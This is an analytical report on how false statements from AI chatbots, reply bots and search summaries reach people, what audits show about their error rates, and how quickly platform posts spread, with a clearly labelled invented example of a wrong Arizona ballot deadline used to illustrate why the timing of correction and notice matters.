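# How quickly falsehoods from AI agents spread, and how much the speed of correction matters

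## How a false statement by an AI system reaches people

AI systems answer questions, summarise search results, reply to posts and carry out tasks for a very large number of people, and some of what they state is false. In this report, an AI agent is any AI system that a company has deployed to answer, post or act on its own, such as a chatbot, an automatic reply account on a social platform, or the summary at the top of search results. Researchers have long studied how false rumours spread among people and how well corrections follow them. A falsehood from an AI agent reaches people by a partly different route, which changes both how fast a correction has to be and whom it has to reach.

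### One wrong deadline

When the signature on an Arizona mail ballot does not match the one on file, the voter may confirm it after Election Day. The law allows five calendar days for the 2026 elections, while an older rule allowed five business days. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that when researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six leading chatbots about the deadline in English and Spanish in June 2026, five gave the old rule in at least one language. For the November election, the old rule puts the deadline on Tuesday the 10th, two days after the actual deadline of Sunday the 8th.

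The rest of the story is invented, to show how such an error can spread. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 4 November, a voter in Phoenix learns that the county has questioned her signature. She asks a chatbot how long she has, reads "five business days" and writes Tuesday in her diary. By Saturday, 400 voters have got the same answer. One of them, meaning to help, posts a screenshot to a neighbourhood group, where 3,000 people see it and a few repost it. At 3 p.m. on Friday, a county election worker sees the screenshot and writes to the company. Its engineers trace the answer to an out-of-date web page, and from noon on Saturday the chatbot gives the right date. The company does not tell the people who asked earlier. The voter in Phoenix goes to the county office on Monday, a day late, and her ballot does not count.

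Each of the 400 answers is an *emission*, one instance of an AI system stating a given falsehood to someone. An *exposure* is one person seeing the falsehood, whether from the AI system or from somebody who repeats it, so the screenshot added about 3,000 exposures but no emissions. Posting the screenshot was a *relay*, the repetition of a falsehood by a person or another AI system that received it. The reposts that branch out from the screenshot form a *cascade*. On Saturday the engineers made a *repair*, which is any change that stops the AI system from stating the falsehood again. The company did not give *notice*, which is a correction delivered to people who have already seen the falsehood.

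Exposure and relay need separate names because much of the harm happens without any relay. Models of rumour often borrow from epidemiology, and one that *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) describes has a compartment for sceptics, people who meet a story and choose not to spread it. The voter in Phoenix didn't spread what she read either, but she believed it and lost her vote. States United's *AI and Elections* lists the usual ways a wrong answer hurts a voter, none of which requires a repost: a missed deadline, an incomplete application, or a trip to the wrong polling place. According to Bureau of AI's incident-tracker entry *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, an Australian fireworks firm lost its chance to contest an $80,000 seizure after it emailed its application to a wrong address that ChatGPT had given it in one private chat.

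When people share an AI system's false statement, it can reach many more people than the system told directly. According to a letter from state election officials reported by Fortune (2024), X's chatbot Grok gave false ballot deadlines only to paying subscribers in 2024, but posts on several platforms spread the claim to millions of people.

### Detection, repair and notice

*Correction latency* is the time from the first emission until a correction takes effect. In the Arizona story, detection took 54 hours, from Wednesday morning to the email on Friday afternoon, and repair took another 21, so the latency for new askers was 75 hours. Notice was never given, so for the voter in Phoenix the latency had no end. Slow detection, repair or notice can each delay a correction even when the other two are quick.

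Errors take longer to detect when an AI system makes them consistently. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, put the same multiple-choice questions to language models in several equivalent forms, for example with the options in a different order. On a question about a pregnant patient and a test for Lyme disease, one version of Llama 3 changed its answer as the order changed, while another repeatedly chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. The researchers count an answer as stable if two randomly chosen forms of the question produce the same choice at least 80 per cent of the time. Common automatic detectors look for inconsistent answers, so they tend to catch the first kind of error and miss the second. A stable error also reaches everyone who asks the question, and outdated information is one of its typical causes. The experiments used multiple-choice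 tests and fairly small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to current chatbots. The weakness of the method does carry over, because a detector that looks for inconsistency can't catch an error the system makes consistently.

Users who check an answer with a second chatbot are not much safer. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of factual questions, measured how often pairs of models get the same questions wrong, and found an overlap of 62 per cent between two Claude models and 66 per cent between two DeepSeek models. In the Arizona tests, chatbots from different companies made the same error. An outsider who knows the truth then has to notice the error and reach the company, which is why de la Fuente and colleagues ask developers for clearer ways for officials and researchers to report errors. They found the Arizona error more than four months before the general election. Whether or not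 that answer was corrected, chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong on the eve of the vote, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

How long a correction takes depends on where the chatbot got the falsehood. If it copies the falsehood from an outdated page, somebody has to update the page or direct the chatbot to another source. If the model learned it in training, the company can add an instruction, block the topic or retrain the model. De la Fuente and colleagues trace many of the errors they found to specific sources that someone could correct. In Arizona, they suspect that none of the chatbots could easily find current information, in which case one better official page might correct several companies' chatbots at once.

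A repair can also seem complete when it is not. Utah asks mail voters for four identifying digits, but a ballot without them can still count if the signature checks out. When the researchers asked about that rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those also mentioned the signature check. An engineer who tests a repair with the exact question from the complaint may see a correct answer while answers to related questions still contain the mistake. Giving a model documents to consult does not fully solve this problem. Ganesh and colleagues found that it lowers the overall error rate but introduces new inconsistency, because the wording of the question affects which documents the system retrieves.

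Warning people who received a false answer is a separate task from repairing the system. Public health makes a similar distinction. CDC's *Lesson 6*, a US government training text on outbreaks, lists control measures and the communication of findings as different steps and adds that their order varies in practice. The Arizona county could have posted a warning on Friday, before the company had changed anything. The company has an incentive to stop at the repair, because complaints about new answers then end and nothing on its own screens shows that 400 people still have the wrong day in their diaries. It also has no record of the 3,000 people who saw the screenshot.

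### What differs from a human rumour

Epidemiologists distinguish between outbreaks that spread from person to person and outbreaks with a continuous source, such as polluted drinking water (an example from Columbia University's teaching page on the subject). Rumours spread from person to person, and whether one grows depends on its *reproduction number*, the average number of further posts that one post directly causes. If that number is below 1, the rumour dies out. A chatbot's error is more like an outbreak with a continuous source, because it reaches new people for as long as they keep asking, even if none of them passes it on.

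A falsehood from an AI system can reach people even if it is dull, whereas a human rumour has to be worth telling. Krueger and Osler (2025), in *AI Gossip*, describe the pressure on people to make gossip juicy but plausible, because a wildly false story makes listeners doubt the teller. A wrong deadline for confirming a signature would be too dull to spread as gossip. It reached 400 voters because they needed to know the deadline, and people who need a fact are likely to act on it.

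Someone who spreads a rumour also risks their reputation. A neighbour who gives out the wrong date will probably hear about it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with chatbots, which can produce fluent, confident statements at scale and at low cost, only weakly constrained by checking or reputation.

A false answer in a private chat reaches one reader, who asked because she did not know, whereas a false public post reaches some people who know better. Krueger and Osler write that the reporter Kevin Roose found out only from screenshots sent by friends and readers that several chatbots were describing him in hostile terms. They also argue that the hostility spread between chatbots through training data, but this rests on what AI researchers thought likely, and nobody has traced the path. The screenshots are solid evidence of something narrower, that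 the subject of a private falsehood may learn of it only after others have.

Private exposure may also have a more lasting effect. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages between chatbots and 19 people whose conversations had turned delusional. The people influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on the people lasted longer. These 19 cases were unusual, and a delusion is much more serious than a wrong date, so they cannot establish how ordinary errors affect people. But they give some reason to doubt that a belief fades once the system stops reinforcing it.

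A chatbot's false statement is easier to correct than a rumour in two ways. First, one repair can stop the chatbot from repeating the statement to anyone who asks later, whereas the person who started a rumour cannot stop everyone who now repeats it. In Arizona, though, five companies would each have had to make a repair, or someone would have had to fix the page they shared. Second, nobody keeps a list of who heard a rumour, but a company that lets users reopen old chats has to store them, so it could in principle search for everyone who got the wrong date. In practice, some users delete their chats or never log in, and the falsehood may be worded in many ways.

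Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model both routes together mathematically. In each period, people pass errors to one another and AI systems add more, while checking or forgetting removes a share of both. As people get more of their information from AI, what they hear from one another has less influence. The economists assume this trade-off and do not measure it, but it offers a sensible explanation of why controlling the source could come to matter more than controlling reposts. In their model, AI systems also train on what people repeat, so a system can emit a relayed falsehood again after a repair.

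### Five kinds of deployment

These differences apply more strongly to AI agents in some settings than in others. The categories below are based on how an agent is used, so one product can belong to several.

| Deployment | Who sees a false statement | Who can object on the spot | What a repair leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply bot, which answers posts in the open | The asker and everyone who reads the thread | Any reader | The false reply and its reposts |
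| Private chat assistant, which answers one user at a time | The asker | Nobody else | The asker's belief, the saved chat, any screenshot |
| Search summary, an AI-written answer above the results | Anyone who searches for the topic, including people who never chose to ask an AI | Nobody else, though the linked pages may contradict it | The searchers' beliefs, often with no list of who they are |
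| Agent that publishes or acts, for example by writing articles or filing forms | Readers and recipients, who may not know that an AI was involved | A recipient who knows better | The article, the message or the deed |
| Chain of agents, each working from the output of the one before | Often no person until the last step | Another agent, if it checks | Copies in the memory and output of later agents |

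Agents that publish can already reach many people. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an estimate that AI now writes or helps to write about a third of new web text. Some of this text is one AI system's rewording of another's work, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that information can degrade as it passes between systems in this way, even if no one intends harm.

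Researchers disagree about how badly a claim degrades as bots pass it on. Krueger and Osler call gossip between bots "feral" because no bot stops a story for sounding unlikely. The experiments in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* suggest more restraint. Whether an AI agent adopted a claim depended on the claim's plausibility, the source's reliability and the disposition the experimenters had given the agent. That selectivity would stop an implausible story sooner than a deadline that is wrong by two days.

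How much harm is prevented by correcting a falsehood an hour or a day sooner depends on how often the system is wrong, how many people see the error, how soon they act on it, and how quickly reposting slows, so no single figure fits every deployment. If the Arizona company had made its repair a day sooner, it would have spared the voters who asked on the last day, but it would not have helped the voter in Phoenix, who had asked on Wednesday. A message to her on Saturday would have left her a day to act, while one on Monday evening would have been too late. Hours might matter more with a public reply bot, if most reposts come early. If an agent has already filed a form, even an immediate correction may come too late.

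## Audits of how often AI systems are wrong and how many people see it

The number of false answers an AI agent gives in a day is the number of questions people ask it times the share it answers falsely. Multiplying that by the number of people who see each answer gives the number of exposures before anyone passes the answers on. Outsiders cannot see a company's chat logs, so most auditors write their own questions, ask the system and grade its answers. The resulting error rate is for the auditors' questions, which may differ a lot from the public's. X is an exception because users there question AI agents publicly, so researchers can collect their questions.

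### Fact-checks on X

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected every English-language fact-check request that X users sent to two reply bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. They counted 1,671,841 requests, or roughly 7,000 a day, which made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots. Most concerned politics, economics and current events. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, reports that by March 2026 tens of thousands of users a day were asking Grok for fact-checks.

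The researchers measured accuracy on 100 posts that human fact-checkers had rated. Grok's ratings agreed with the humans' 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 per cent of the time, so a disagreement with them is not necessarily an error by the bot. Grok fell short of that human standard by about ten percentage points and Perplexity by about six, and both gaps were statistically significant. The versions of Grok that programmers reach through its API, an interface for software, are the most convenient for an auditor to test. They agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot the public used, and did not differ significantly from the human standard.

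A second comparison gives a minimum error rate without any human grader. On 13.6 per cent of the posts that both bots rated, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false. At least one bot must be wrong each time, so their average error rate across all the posts they both rated is at least 6.8 per cent. It is probably higher, since both bots can be wrong about the same post. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an earlier version of the same research, which compared the bots with Community Notes, X's system of corrections that users write and rate. Of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading, the bots rated 21 to 28 per cent as true.

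In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a bot's fact-check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants were told which model had written the check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, while the reverse held for Perplexity. The experiment measured the average effect of the checks, but wrong verdicts probably influence readers too, because readers usually can't tell them from right ones.

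Grok's replies are also public. In a separate sample, *Fact-check?* (2026) found a median reply time of 59 seconds and about thirty Grok answers for every post that displayed a Community Note.

### Questions about the news

The widest audit of news answers by human graders is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters, working in 14 languages, graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant issue in 45 per cent of answers, a figure the union was still quoting in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Many of those issues concerned sourcing, so a better estimate of falsehoods is the 20 per cent of answers with major accuracy problems, such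 as invented details or outdated information, which the EBU gives in its press release (2025). On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue of any type fell from 51 to 37 per cent between an earlier BBC study and this one.

A larger, newer audit found a similar overall error rate but big differences between products. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, covers 12,542 answers on politics, the economy, health care and everyday consumer matters. About 30 per cent contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9 per cent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars. Forum AI graded the answers using AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to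 show that 43 per cent is worse than 9, but not to measure a rate as low as 9 per cent precisely.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, instead keeps a catalogue of provably false claims that are spreading online and tests whether chatbots repeat them. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading tools did so 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28 per cent across 11 tools in January 2026. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies had updated their chatbots to search the web and to answer more prompts instead of declining. These otherwise welcome changes may explain part of the rise to 35 per cent. A chatbot that declines to answer repeats no falsehoods, but it doesn't help anyone either. The January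 test used only ten claims, so one or two unusually convincing ones could shift the average.

In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tried the method on both chatbots and search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used two questions for each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR passed an answer only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct.

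NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search results. It counted search results as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the false story at all. Chatbots failed less often than the search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Asking a chatbot instead of using a search engine might therefore reduce a person's chance of seeing a falsehood.

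### Search summaries

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They split the resulting AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the full text of the pages the Overview cited. They found that 11.0 per cent of the claims lacked support, though an unsupported claim may still be true. In most cases no cited page mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted it in 2.7 per cent of cases, and in another 1.4 per cent the cited pages disagreed with each other. The researchers did not collect videos or social media posts, so they missed any support those contained. On their most generous assumption about those sources, 5.3 per cent of claims would still lack support.

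A low error rate per claim can mean a high error rate per answer. The average Overview made about 13 claims. If each had an independent 2.7 per cent chance of being false, about 30 per cent of Overviews would contain at least one false claim. That is the same as Forum AI's overall rate for chatbot answers, so the two audits may differ less than 2.7 and 30 suggest. Real errors are not independent, though. If the unsupported claims had fallen at random on Overviews of average length, about 22 per cent of Overviews would have had none, but 42 per cent had none. Differences in length explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that errors cluster in some answers.

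Other auditors tested whether the main answer was right. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions built by OpenAI. Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. But they also became harder to check, as the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Google objected that SimpleQA itself contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

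The audits' results on medical questions differ sharply. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) estimates that the cited source supported only 57 per cent of the statements it could score, give or take about 12 points, whereas Xu and colleagues found support for 95 per cent of claims in the health category. Different grading rules probably explain much of the gap. The medical audit checked each statement against the text cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the Overview cited. Their health sample was also small, at 74 Overviews against 3,474.

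| Audit | Sample | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | News answers from 4 assistants, 18 countries | A major accuracy problem, in a journalist's judgement | 20% of answers |
| Forum AI, 2026 | 3,136 prompts to 4 chatbots | At least one factual error, in an AI judge's view | About 30% of answers |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims, 11 chatbots | Repeating the false claim | Just over 28% |
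| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories, 6 chatbots | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% of answers |
| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | 98,020 claims in Google's AI Overviews | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% of claims |
| Oumi, February 2026 | 4,326 factual searches on Google | A wrong main answer | 9% of Overviews |
| *Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026 | 12,175 cited statements in medical Overviews | The cited text does not support the statement | About 43% of statements |

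Companies update their models every few months, so all these rates describe products that have since changed.

### Trick questions, averages and breaking news

NewsGuard's method measures how well a chatbot resists falsehoods that are already circulating. Most questions people ask do not involve these falsehoods. If one question in 200 did, and a chatbot failed on 28 per cent of those, it would fail on 0.14 per cent of all questions for this reason. Google raised a similar objection to NPR, calling its queries "rare". The objection is fair about the total number of failures, but correct answers may matter most on these rare questions.

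Tests with more ordinary questions find milder errors of a different kind. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on civic matters such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the sensitive topics. But the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated facts and presented rules from one part of the UK as applying everywhere. The consumer group Which? found similar errors. ChatGPT, for example, said that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen area. These errors are much closer to the Arizona deadline than to propaganda, and an audit built from false stories would miss them.

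An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed, which matters a great deal for correction. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an AI system the same 1,000 questions, and 1 per cent of the million answers are false. Those 10,000 false answers could be spread evenly, with ten people getting a false answer to each question, or they could all come from ten questions that the system gets wrong for everybody. Fixing one question early could spare nearly a thousand people a false answer in the second case, but no single fix would help much in the first.

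When news breaks, many people often ask AI models the same thing within hours, before reliable accounts exist, and models from different companies draw on the same limited material. From February 2026, Full Fact (2026) put claims to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing its own fact-checks of them. It lists 33 claims on which at least one model made a major error before the fact-check was published. On 12 of them, models from at least two companies made the same error. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. In five cases a model repeated its error after the fact-check had appeared. Full Fact does not say how many answers were right, so these figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate. OpenAI and Google also objected that the charity had used developer channels instead of the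 consumer products, and Google said that its current Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

Even one bot can give conflicting answers to the same question. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined 312 Grok replies about one AI-generated video of a ruined airport in June 2025. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 per cent of the replies described the damage as real. Grok's average accuracy over a year would be almost useless for judging the answers people got that afternoon.

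Major events can also bring more AI answers. Google says it holds back Overviews on rapidly evolving topics, yet Xu and colleagues saw them on 32.1 per cent of searches on the day the Artemis II moon mission launched, against 13.7 per cent overall. Several of the models that Full Fact tested said a fake image of Earth from that mission was real. Nobody has shown that the Overviews made the same mistake, but demand for answers, the number of AI answers and the risk that several systems make the same error can all rise on the same day.

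### How many people see the answers and check them

Google reports more than 2 billion users of AI Overviews. Chatbots have a smaller audience for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10 per cent of respondents used them for news, up three points in a year, and 16 per cent of those under 35 did, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026).

Most users probably do not check what they read. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Survey respondents may overstate how often they click, but a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite supports the same conclusion. Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 per cent and increased searches that ended without a click by 33 per cent.

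A list of respectable sources may discourage readers from checking an AI answer. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. Claude had the best sources of the four chatbots in Forum AI's audit, but more than four in ten of its answers contained an error.

Much less is known about what people do after they see an AI answer. Clicking a link is only a rough sign that someone checked the answer, and click data don't show whether they acted on it or sent it to a friend. Xu and colleagues say their study could not address how errors affect belief.

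### A low and a high estimate

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. The New York Times article multiplied the yearly figure by Oumi's error rate and got tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That calculation is correct only if every search shows an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives up to 225 billion wrong answers a year from the same audit, which is the result if half of all searches show an Overview.

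The high case below uses that half and Oumi's 9 per cent error rate. The low case uses the 13.7 per cent of trending searches on which Xu and colleagues saw an Overview, and an error rate of 1 per cent. That rate is a guess, which assumes ordinary searches are much easier than SimpleQA, because none of these audits graded the main answer on a fair sample of ordinary searches. Both cases count one reader per search.

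| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a day | 13.7 billion | 13.7 billion |
| Share that show an Overview | 13.7% | 50% |
| Share of Overviews with a wrong main answer | 1% | 9% |
| Wrong main answers a day | about 19 million | about 616 million |

The two cases differ by a factor of 33, and most of the difference comes from the error rate. Even the low case is a very large number of errors, but most of them harm nobody. For example, one wrong answer in Oumi's test said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986.

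The most important unknown is the share of wrong answers that lead people to act in ways that harm them. If it is one in 10,000, the low and high cases imply about 1,900 and 62,000 harmful acts a day; at one in 100, they imply about 190,000 and 6.2 million. Judging how much faster correction would help also requires knowing how long people wait before they act. A company could estimate both by choosing an error it has already fixed and asking a sample of the users who received it what they did and when.

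## Platform records of how fast false posts spread

When somebody posts a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, the platform logs the time of every repost. Researchers have used such logs to measure how quickly a falsehood spreads, and so how many hours there are to correct it before most of its audience has seen it. Most of this work concerns rumours that people started, but several recent studies cover AI reply bots and AI-generated pictures and videos.

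### True and false stories on Twitter

The best-known measurements come from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which covers Twitter from 2006 to 2017. The researchers used verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, which agreed with one another 95 to 98 per cent of the time. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to these organisations' websites, found the tweet each reply answered, and collected all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades of true, false and mixed stories, spread by about 3 million people.

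True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, counting only users who tweeted or retweeted the story, not everyone who read it. True cascades rarely passed 1,000 people, whereas the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The sixfold figure therefore rests on a few unusually successful true stories. Users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. False stories also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and this novelty may partly explain why people shared them.

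To find out whether bots caused the difference in how true and false stories spread, Vosoughi and colleagues ran their analysis with and without the accounts that detection software had flagged as automated. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so the difference came from people. Bots from 2017 and earlier could not write a fluent answer to a stranger's question, so the finding may not hold for current AI agents.

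A cascade that reaches many people is usually also deep and broad, so a difference in size can look like several separate differences. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the same data, comparing true and false cascades of equal size, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but stories that reach 100 people spread in much the same pattern whether they are true or false.

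Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* uses a simple epidemic model to show why this can happen. Suppose a post gets three reposts. All three people may have reposted the original directly, or they may have formed a chain, each reposting the previous post. A higher reproduction number makes a post more likely to get three reposts, but among posts that do, it doesn't change how likely a chain is. True and false stories could therefore spread by the same process with different reproduction numbers.

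A falsehood that is somewhat more tempting to repost can reach a much bigger audience. If the reproduction number R (the average number of reposts each post prompts) is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − R) posts, counting the original. To take two invented values, an R of 0.5 gives an average of two posts, while an R 70 per cent higher, at 0.85, gives 6.7.

"Falsehood spreads faster" therefore mostly means that people repost false stories more often. It doesn't mean that a platform could recognise a falsehood by how it spreads. Ugander concludes that restraining accounts with many followers, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains of reposts, would slow true and false news equally. He prefers measures that make people less likely to repost falsehoods in particular, such as asking them to consider a story's accuracy before they share it.

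On Facebook, misinformation spread more slowly than other posts. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) examined about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Misinformation grew more slowly even when they compared cascades of the same size, and it relied more on long chains of individual users. The researchers think Facebook's rules are the most likely reason for those chains. Pages and groups that repeatedly posted misinformation lost visibility, but individual users did not, so falsehoods had to travel from friend to friend. How fast a falsehood spreads seems to depend a good deal on the platform and its rules at the time.

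The Facebook data also have the advantage of recording whose post a user reshared. X and several similar platforms typically credit every reshare to the original poster, as *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains. Researchers who use Twitter data can count reposts directly but have to infer who got the story from whom. The finding that false cascades were larger is therefore more reliable than any finding about their shape.

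### The stories that fact-checkers choose

All these comparisons depend on which claims fact-checkers chose to check. Of the Facebook posts with at least 100 reshares, they had rated about 114,000 false and only about 2,000 true, and had not rated some 12 million. Facebook also suggested posts to fact-checkers, using signals that probably favoured widely seen posts. A sample built this way will miss many false posts that hardly spread, which makes falsehoods seem to spread more than they do. The true stories are unusual too, because fact-checkers seldom examine claims that nobody doubts. MIT Sloan's *False news spreads widely and easily* (2018) describes the Twitter sample as "contested news stories", so Vosoughi and colleagues did not compare falsehoods with ordinary news.

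To test whether the fact-checkers' choice of stories had biased the result, three students investigated 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and agreed on the verdict for 90 per cent of them. False stories again spread farther and faster, by nearly the same margins, which is good evidence that it had not. But the students worked from a list produced by rumour-detection software, which would probably not flag a wrong ballot deadline in a neighbourhood group. There is little reason to assume that the 70 per cent advantage applies to dull errors of that kind.

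### How long a post keeps its audience

A post's *half-life* is the time it takes to draw half of the direct reactions it will ever draw. Some studies count views instead of reactions, which is closer to counting exposures. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over eleven hours, and once more after 24 hours. For Facebook, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) tracked likes, shares and comments on public posts. Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* gives the study's main results, which cover 2.6 million posts by news and entertainment pages. *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages* (2019) looked at reactions to companies' Facebook pages. *User Location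 Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) recorded activity on new posts on the Chinese platform Weibo every five minutes for a day.

| Platform and date | What the researchers counted | How quickly it came | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, January 2023 | Views in the first 24 hours | Half within 79.5 minutes (median) | Pfeffer and colleagues |
| Facebook news and entertainment pages, summer 2023 | Likes, shares, comments | Half within 3 hours (median); 83.5% within 48 hours | Northeastern University |
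| Facebook brand pages, published 2019 | Reactions | 34% within 1 hour; 84% within a day | *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages* |
| Weibo, spring 2022 | Views and comments | Most within 4 hours | *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* |

On all three platforms, a correction that takes a day will miss most of the people who see a typical post. But a half-life can also lead readers to underestimate how many views come later. If the remaining views halved with every half-life, as in radioactive decay, a tweet would have only 12 per cent of its views still to come after four hours, and less than 1 per cent after ten.

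Pfeffer and colleagues found a slower decline. New views peaked 72 seconds after posting, on average, and then fell at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the tweet's age. After the first few minutes, each doubling of that age adds about the same number of views, so hours four to eight bring about as many as hours two to four. A curve of this kind with a half-life of 79.5 minutes leaves 31 per cent of the first day's views to come after four hours, 15 per cent after ten and 2 per cent after 21. The curve is an approximation, but it fits the researchers' other data fairly well. It puts 28 per cent of the views in the first 20 minutes, and they measured about 27 per cent.

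Some tweets keep gaining views after the first day. Pfeffer and colleagues found that views of just over a third of tweets grew by more than 10 per cent in the following two days, so their claim that about 95 per cent of tweets get no relevant number of views after 24 hours seems too strong.

The typical post is also a poor guide to the posts that do the most harm. The median tweet in their larger sample had seven views after half an hour, and a falsehood that only seven people see does little harm. On the English-language Facebook pages, the top 1 per cent of posts drew 58 per cent of all engagement. Popular posts also last longer. The research group Cybersecurity for Democracy found that about 78 per cent of non-viral Facebook posts drew four-fifths of their lifetime engagement within one day, while viral posts took two days. One reason is that each repost puts the story in front of new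 people and starts a new period of attention. González-Bailón and colleagues found that 68 per cent of Facebook posts with at least 100 reshares kept growing for a week or more, although they grew most in the first 24 hours.

A correction within an hour or two can therefore reach a large part of the audience for almost any post. A correction after a day is nearly useless for an ordinary post, but it may still reach many people if the post is one of the few that went viral. People are also most likely to notice and report those viral posts. However, all the measurements in the table date from 2023 or earlier, and none covers an app like TikTok, whose feed depends less on whom a user follows.

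### How far Grok's replies travel

Grok replies publicly on X, so researchers can see how many views its answers get. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of user requests and Grok replies from March to May 2025, the first months after X added the bot. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Nearly 80 per cent of the requests were replies within existing threads, where casual readers seldom look.

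By this measure, a false reply from Grok usually stops spreading at once. But a public error is easier to catch only if someone who knows better sees it. With 44 views and no replies, most errors probably go unchallenged, almost as they would in a private chat.

The total number of views can still be large. Renault and colleagues counted roughly 7,000 fact-check requests a day to Grok and Perplexity. If the replies drew audiences like those in Bobek and colleagues' sample, where the median was 44 views, they would receive at least 154,000 views a day in total. The real figure could be far higher, because the median doesn't show how many people saw the most popular replies. A company therefore doesn't need to publicly correct most wrong replies, but it should quickly review the few that many people have seen.

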